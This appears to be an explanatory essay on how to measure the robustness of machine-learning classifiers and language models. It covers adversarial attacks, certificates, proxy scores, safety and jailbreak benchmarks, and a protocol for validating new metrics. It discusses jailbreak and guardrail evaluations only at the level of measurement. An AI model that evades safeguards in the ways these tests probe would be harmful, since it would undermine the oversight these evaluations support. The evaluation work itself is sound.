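Suppose an assessor has to test a classifier that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs, using a test set of 200 melanomas and 800 harmless spots. ISO/IEC's Part 2 lists several natural changes in medical images, including changes in the patient's position, room lighting and noise from image processing.

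| Photographs | Melanomas found | Harmless spots recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 190 | 744 | 93.4% |
| Rotated by up to 5 degrees | 188 | 740 | 92.8% |
| With added noise | 186 | 738 | 92.4% |
| 10% darker | 184 | 744 | 92.8% |
| 25% darker | 172 | 752 | 92.4% |

Assessor A expects clinics to use standard lamps, so she tests the classifier on rotated, noisy and 10% darker images. She allows accuracy to drop by 2 points on average. It drops by 0.7, so the classifier passes.

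Assessor B expects family doctors to take the photographs in ordinary rooms, so he tests images darkened by 25% instead of 10%. He also considers a missed melanoma much worse than a false alarm, and allows any one change to the images to lower the share of melanomas found by at most 5 points. Darkening the images lowers that share from 95% to 86%, so the classifier fails.

The two verdicts depend on both the size of the change and the metric. The classifier would pass A's accuracy rule even on the 25% darker images, because it misses more melanomas there but also raises fewer false alarms. It would pass B's rule if he tested only 10% darker images, where the share of melanomas found falls by 3 percentage points.

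Even that pass would be uncertain. The drop of 3 points represents six melanomas. If the classifier's answer changed on no other melanomas, the 95% margin is about 2.4 points either way, so the true drop could be more than 5 points. An assessor who wants the whole range below the limit would fail the classifier.

A third assessor might also test the classifier under attack, because Article 15 requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. A network without adversarial training usually gets almost nothing right under a strong attack, so this classifier would probably fail at any reasonable pass mark. The verdict would depend on whether anyone has a motive to tamper with the photographs, such as a false insurance claim.

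A precise statement of the intended use can settle part of the disagreement. If the provider sells only to clinics with standard lamps, B has little reason to test 25% darker images. But the statement can't determine how many extra missed melanomas are acceptable. That depends on how well doctors do without the classifier and on whether a doctor checks its answers.

The written justification lets others examine each assessor's choices and repeat the test, but it doesn't make the verdicts comparable. A hospital that sees a pass from assessor A for one product and a fail from assessor B for another can't conclude that the first is more robust. Under Part 2, a comparison requires the same task, the same set of inputs and the same objective for both networks.

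## What a useful general metric would need

A general robustness metric would let a hospital compare verdicts like those of the two melanoma assessors. It would have to meet nine requirements, and a proposed metric can be tested against each.

### Tracking the worst case on new models

The metric's ranking of models should match their ranking by robustness to the strongest attacks, even for kinds of model its designers never used. To test this, the designers fix the metric's formula and settings, then apply it to a new family of networks.

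Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested whether an older measure of a network's complexity, called effective dimensionality, also indicates its robustness. It roughly counts the directions in which a network's weights matter to its loss:

N = λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ + z) + … + λ_k ÷ (λ_k + z)

Each λ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction, and z is a constant. With z = 1, curvatures of 99, 1 and 0.01 contribute 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so N is 1.5. Networks with a lower N were generally more robust, but ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets didn't follow the trend. In another experiment, on adversarial training, Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, mainly poorly trained models, before fitting a line. Someone testing a new network doesn't know in advance whether it is an outlier.

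### A known direction of error

Users should know whether the metric overestimates or underestimates robustness. Attacks overestimate robust accuracy and certificates underestimate it. When two attacks give different results, the lower one is therefore closer to the truth. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network's robust accuracy was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, so the true value is at most about 42%.

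The test uses networks whose minimum distances are known exactly, such as linear classifiers and networks small enough for a complete verifier to handle. A metric fails if it sometimes overestimates the distance and sometimes underestimates it.

### The same score for the same decisions

Two networks that give the same answer to every possible input are equally robust and should get the same score. One test of this is to multiply all the logits by a positive constant, and many scores fail it. Another test, for ReLU networks, is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The neuron's output becomes ten times larger, but the next layer cancels the change, so the network computes the same function.

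RDI, the score based on distances between feature vectors, fails this test. Suppose the class centres differ only in the output of one neuron, with InterD = 4, and images within a class differ only in the output of a second neuron, with IntraD = 1. RDI is then (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75. Rescaling the second neuron raises IntraD to 10, and RDI falls to (4 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.6, although the network's answers are unchanged.

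### Hard to raise without raising robustness

The easiest test is to score a model that does nothing useful. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tried this on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a language model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records found with the share of "unsafe" labels that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

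F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Incompetence can also raise a score. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and an agent that tries but fails counts as safe. The highest safety score among 18 models went to Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. (The model with the lowest science score did badly on AgentHarm too, so incompetence alone isn't enough.)

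A harder test is to train a network directly to raise its score on the metric, and then attack the network. Developers may do something similar by accident when a test is public. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined ten models that screen prompts for harmful content. It reports a 57.2-percentage-point gap between results on public benchmarks and results on new prompts, possibly because of overfitting or leaked test data.

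### Threat model, error estimate and cost

A metric needs a stated threat model. Two testers who have only the written description should be able to run the same test without guessing the norm, the perturbation size or the number of tries.

A useful metric also needs an error estimate, such as a 95% confidence interval. If a tester repeats the measurement on many random samples of test images, about 95% of the intervals should contain the result for the full test set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model, which gives a margin of error of up to about 3 percentage points. Such a margin covers only sampling error and doesn't account for successful adversarial examples that the attack didn't find.

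The tester should know in advance how much computation the metric will need and be able to adjust that amount. More computation should also bring the estimate closer to the truth. An attack ensemble meets this second condition because it keeps the smallest change found so far, so further steps cannot make the estimate worse.

### A unit that means the same across tasks

A score of 10 should mean the same thing for a chatbot as for a model that predicts the paths of cars. Researchers can test a proposed unit by checking that it gives equal scores to two systems that fail equally often, and with equally serious results, against equally determined attackers.

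The share of cases in which an attacker succeeds comes closest to a general metric, since it has the same range in every task. But two models with the same 10% rate may have faced attackers with very different powers, such as one who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 and one who gets 100 jailbreak attempts. The number of tries an attacker needs is also hard to compare across tasks, because a try may be one gradient step or an hour of an expert's work.

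### Information beyond accuracy and capability

A robustness score is redundant if it only reflects a model's accuracy or general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested many safety benchmarks for this redundancy. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 general tests into one capability score, the weighted sum that captured most of the variation between models. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. In every row of the table, a higher benchmark score means a more robust model.

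| Robustness benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: language questions chosen because older models failed them | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE: standard language questions with typos and rewording | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++: the same with stronger changes | 0.458 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
| Jailbreaks refined by another language model | −0.428 |
| Jailbreaks that add computer-optimised text | −0.284 |
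| ImageNet-A | 0.979 |
| PGD on ImageNet at 8/255, on 63 adversarially trained networks | −0.418 |

ImageNet-A ranks models almost exactly as ordinary ImageNet accuracy does. AdvGLUE also adds little, since scores on the unaltered questions already had a correlation of 0.617 with capability. The jailbreak and PGD tests measure something else, and their negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to be less robust. However, a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, because a random number would also have a correlation near zero.

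Newer results suggest that these correlations depend on which models the researchers include. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between capability and jailbreak resistance for 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 for a larger group of 41. Their jailbreaks also differed from those in *Safetywashing*, so the choice of models may not fully explain the change of sign. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safety.

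*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) found a positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness across 326 ImageNet classifiers, most of which had no adversarial training. It measured adversarial robustness as accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks divided by clean accuracy. This score had no significant correlation with robustness to corruptions or to new kinds of image. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the correlation between some benchmarks and robust accuracy changed significantly as the perturbation size, ε, increased.

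A tester can check for added information with a partial correlation, which removes the part that accuracy already explains:

partial = (r_mr − r_ma · r_ra) ÷ √((1 − r_ma²) · (1 − r_ra²))

Here m is the metric, r is robustness under strong attacks and a is plain accuracy. Suppose the metric correlates at 0.70 with robustness and 0.90 with accuracy, and accuracy correlates at 0.75 with robustness. The partial correlation is only about 0.09, so the metric adds almost no information about robustness beyond what accuracy already provides.

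### How the existing methods compare

The next table covers the requirements that concern what a score means.

| Method | Tracks the worst case on new models | Known direction of error | Same decisions, same score | Hard to raise otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, at one ε or over a curve | Partly: unusual defences need their own attack | Yes: too high | Partly: large logits can stop some attacks | Partly: masking raises the score |
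| Certificates | Partly: loose bounds hide robust models | Yes: too low | Partly: rewriting a network can loosen the bounds | Partly: making proofs easier also raises it |
| Random sampling | No: it misses rare failures | Yes: too high for the worst case | Yes: only answers count | Partly: training on the same noise may help with nothing else |
| Fixed test sets | No: nobody chose the changes to fool this model | Partly: too high for the worst case, unknown for new conditions | Yes: only answers count | No: training on similar images raises the score |
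| Fast proxy scores | No: rankings fail for some families | No: errors go both ways | No: most depend on logits or features | No: a staircase layer gives CLEVER its top score |
| Combined scores | Partly: no better than their parts | No: errors in the parts can offset each other | Partly: depends on the parts | Partly: gains on easy parts hide losses |
| Attack tests of language models | Partly: experts find failures that programs miss | No: weak attacks and false alarms pull in opposite directions | Partly: judges may react to style | No: refusing everything gives a perfect score |

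The remaining five requirements mostly concern how usable a score is.

| Method | Threat model | Error estimate | Cost | Common unit | Adds to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Yes: norm, ε and knowledge | Partly: sampling error only | Partly: adjustable, but thousands of passes | Partly: a failure rate, but ε is tied to the task | Yes: accurate networks can score zero |
| Certificates | Yes: every proof names its limits | Yes: with attacks, undecided images give a range | Partly: a time limit leaves some undecided | Partly: as for attacks | Yes: ordinary networks score near zero |
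| Random sampling | Yes: a distribution of changes | Yes: standard margins | Yes: one pass per trial | Partly: a failure rate, for different changes | Partly: weak noise separates few models |
| Fixed test sets | Partly: only the listed changes | Yes: standard margins | Yes: one pass per image | No: tied to one task | Partly: some repeat accuracy |
| Fast proxy scores | Partly: some name no change at all | No: rarely given | Partly: from one pass to over a million | No: scales differ between networks | Partly: RDI added little on two datasets |
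| Combined scores | Partly: only if every part has one | Partly: rarely covers the choice of weights | Partly: the total for all parts | Partly: ratios remove units but not differences in difficulty | Partly: accuracy may be one of the parts |
| Attack tests of language models | Partly: often no agreed number of attempts | Partly: judge errors are hard to bound | Partly: human work is hard to predict | Partly: a success rate, on different requests | Yes: jailbreak results don't simply follow capability |

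### Which requirements conflict

Some of these gaps can't be closed, for mathematical reasons. If P ≠ NP, no metric can be exact, fast and applicable to every ReLU network. A tester who can only try random inputs can't get a firm guarantee from a small number of tries, because they can't rule out rare failures. And one number can't rank two models correctly at every perturbation size if their robustness curves cross.

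Fixing a test's settings makes its compute requirements predictable and its scores comparable, but it also tends to leave blind spots that can inflate a defence's score without the designers noticing, as happened with the MeanSparse additions on RobustBench. This is an observed pattern, and no theorem shows that it must happen to every fixed attack. AutoAttack has held up well for ordinary classifiers.

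Current metrics trade speed against accurate ranking, at least for the networks people train. In the comparison of 1,344 networks, the best measure that needed no attack had a Kendall's τ of only 0.44, but no theorem rules out a better one.

A common unit across tasks is also difficult to define because someone has to decide how a prediction error of one metre compares with a harmful answer from a chatbot. That decision is a value judgement, so more computing can't replace it.

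### One number or a profile

A good practical argument for a single number is that a buyer eventually has to choose one product, and a formula with published weights shows how the choice was made. A buyer who reads a long list of results also weighs them, but nobody else can see how.

Hesse and colleagues' QUBA score combines nine qualities, including accuracy, three kinds of robustness and model size. It expresses each quality as a number of standard deviations from the average model, then takes a weighted average using weights that users can change. The ranking was stable when Hesse and colleagues recalculated the average model from random groups of 100 models, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

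Stability doesn't make the weights right for a particular user. By default, adversarial robustness has a weight of 1/3 out of a total of 6, or about 6%. The top-ranked model, EVA02-B/14, has the lowest adversarial robustness of the top five. A developer who expects attacks would need different weights, and developers who use different weights no longer share a common score.

A profile avoids this by reporting several results separately. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives AutoAttack results at perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, so readers can look up the size that matters to them. But a profile often doesn't produce a clear winner. If two models are equally good and their results on k measures are independent, one beats the other on every measure with probability 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 12.5% for four measures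 and 0.4% for nine. Clear winners are more common in practice because real measures aren't independent. Hesse and colleagues found that most of their nine qualities improve together. Developers can still advertise only their favorable results unless everyone reports the same measures.

A short fixed profile seems better for published comparisons, because a reader can compute a weighted score from the profile but can't recover the profile from the score.

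### A cheap screen followed by attacks

A third approach is to run a quick screen on every model and save the compute-intensive attacks for models on which the screen is inconclusive. This reduces the total compute, and the results can be reported as either a profile or a single number.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a program that does this for image classifiers, using a score similar to RDI. The paper reports a Kendall's τ of 0.82 with AutoAttack's ranking of ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Talluri chose the score's thresholds on the same ten models, so the result isn't an independent test. The published scores put 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the right order. All three mistakes are among the six pairs whose robust accuracies differ by less than one point, so the score did no better than chance on those pairs.

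The timings are also uncertain. A table in the paper lists 14.9 seconds for screening a large network and 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack, while the text gives about 12 and 360 seconds. The calculation below uses the table's figures.

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, and needs those with at least 60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Assume that 20 qualify and that the screen sorts them as follows:

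| | Apparent pass | Uncertain | Apparent fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that qualify | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 80 that don't | 2 | 18 | 60 |

Screening all 100 checkpoints takes about 25 minutes. The developer can then attack only the 25 uncertain checkpoints, or also the 14 apparent passes. The developer could also replace the proxy score with a weak attack, such as 25 steps of PGD, and run AutoAttack on every checkpoint that stays above 60%. Assume the weak attack eliminates 50 of the 80 checkpoints that don't qualify.

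| Plan | AutoAttack runs | GPU hours | Qualifying checkpoints lost | Others accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack everything | 100 | 151 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy score, then attack uncertain cases | 25 | 38 | 1 | 2 |
| Proxy score, then attack uncertain cases and apparent passes | 39 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak attack, then attack survivors | 50 | 76 | 0 | 0 |

Also attacking the checkpoints that appear to pass still saves 61% of the time, or 58% with the paper's other timings, so the discrepancy hardly affects the comparison. The remaining error is the wrongly rejected checkpoint, which is hard to notice. If the developer attacked ten of the 61 rejected checkpoints at random, they would have only a 16% chance of finding it.

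The weak attack saves less time than a proxy score but discards no qualifying checkpoint, because a stronger attack can only lower a checkpoint's accuracy further. Keeping every qualifying checkpoint is worth the extra 17 hours for a model that someone will deploy. A proxy score makes more sense early in development, when losing one good checkpoint matters little.

These savings depend on how much the checkpoints differ in robustness. If most come from the end of one training run and have nearly equal robustness, the screen may be inconclusive for 80 of them. Attacking those 80 would take about 121 hours, a saving of only 20%.

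### A protocol for validating a new metric

Researchers who study how well networks generalise to new data have already developed much of what such a protocol needs. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, noted that most papers proposing a measure tested it on only a few models. They trained over 10,000 networks with systematically varied training settings, tested more than 40 measures on them, and found that some failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* judged measures in each setting separately. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all had difficulty predicting the effect of changes in a network's width and depth.

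A validation of a robustness metric could work as follows:

1. **Fix everything in advance.** The designers publish the formula, the settings, the threat model and the reference attack before they see any results.
2. **Hold out whole families of models.** If they developed the metric on ResNets, they test it on vision transformers and on networks with other kinds of training. They report each family separately and keep the outliers.
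3. **Include models built to fool the metric.** These should include networks with rescaled logits or neurons, networks with a staircase layer, and networks trained to maximise the score.
4. **Check the reference attack.** A metric that agrees with a weak attack may only share its mistakes.
5. **Compare models of similar robustness.** The designers report the rank correlation within narrow bands as well as across all models.
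6. **Compare with plain accuracy.** They report the partial correlation at several perturbation sizes.

A useful general metric must not rate a model as robust if it passes weak tests but fails stronger ones. Some models like this are easy to make, such as networks trained on FGSM examples. The ones in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

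AutoAttack is the obvious reference for image classifiers, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls it the standard tool. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes how to check whether an attack works on a particular network. The tester keeps the network's feature layers and replaces the last layer with a two-class layer that separates points inside the allowed range around an image from points on the edge of that range. The tester therefore knows that an allowed failure exists, and an attack that can't find one is too weak for this network. The tester also runs a random search, because finding a failure is little evidence that the attack works if random search finds one easily too.

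It matters to compare models of similar robustness because a score can separate weak, moderate and strong models while ranking the strong ones at random. Even two attacks can rank strong models differently. In *RobustBlack* (2024), models that resisted AutoAttack better generally also resisted black-box attacks better, but this was not true among the four most robust models. Of those four, the model that did best against AutoAttack did worst against black-box attacks.

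Each band needs enough models. If a score has no relation to robustness, its Kendall's τ on n models still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√( 2 · (2n + 5) ÷ (9 · n · (n − 1)) )

With six models, chance alone often produces rank correlations (τ) between −0.7 and 0.7. With 20 models, the range is about −0.32 to 0.32. Six of Talluri's ten models have robust accuracies between 63% and 67%. Among those six, τ between his score and robust accuracy is 0.73, barely outside the range expected by chance.

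Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with small samples. Across seven models, two of their safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.
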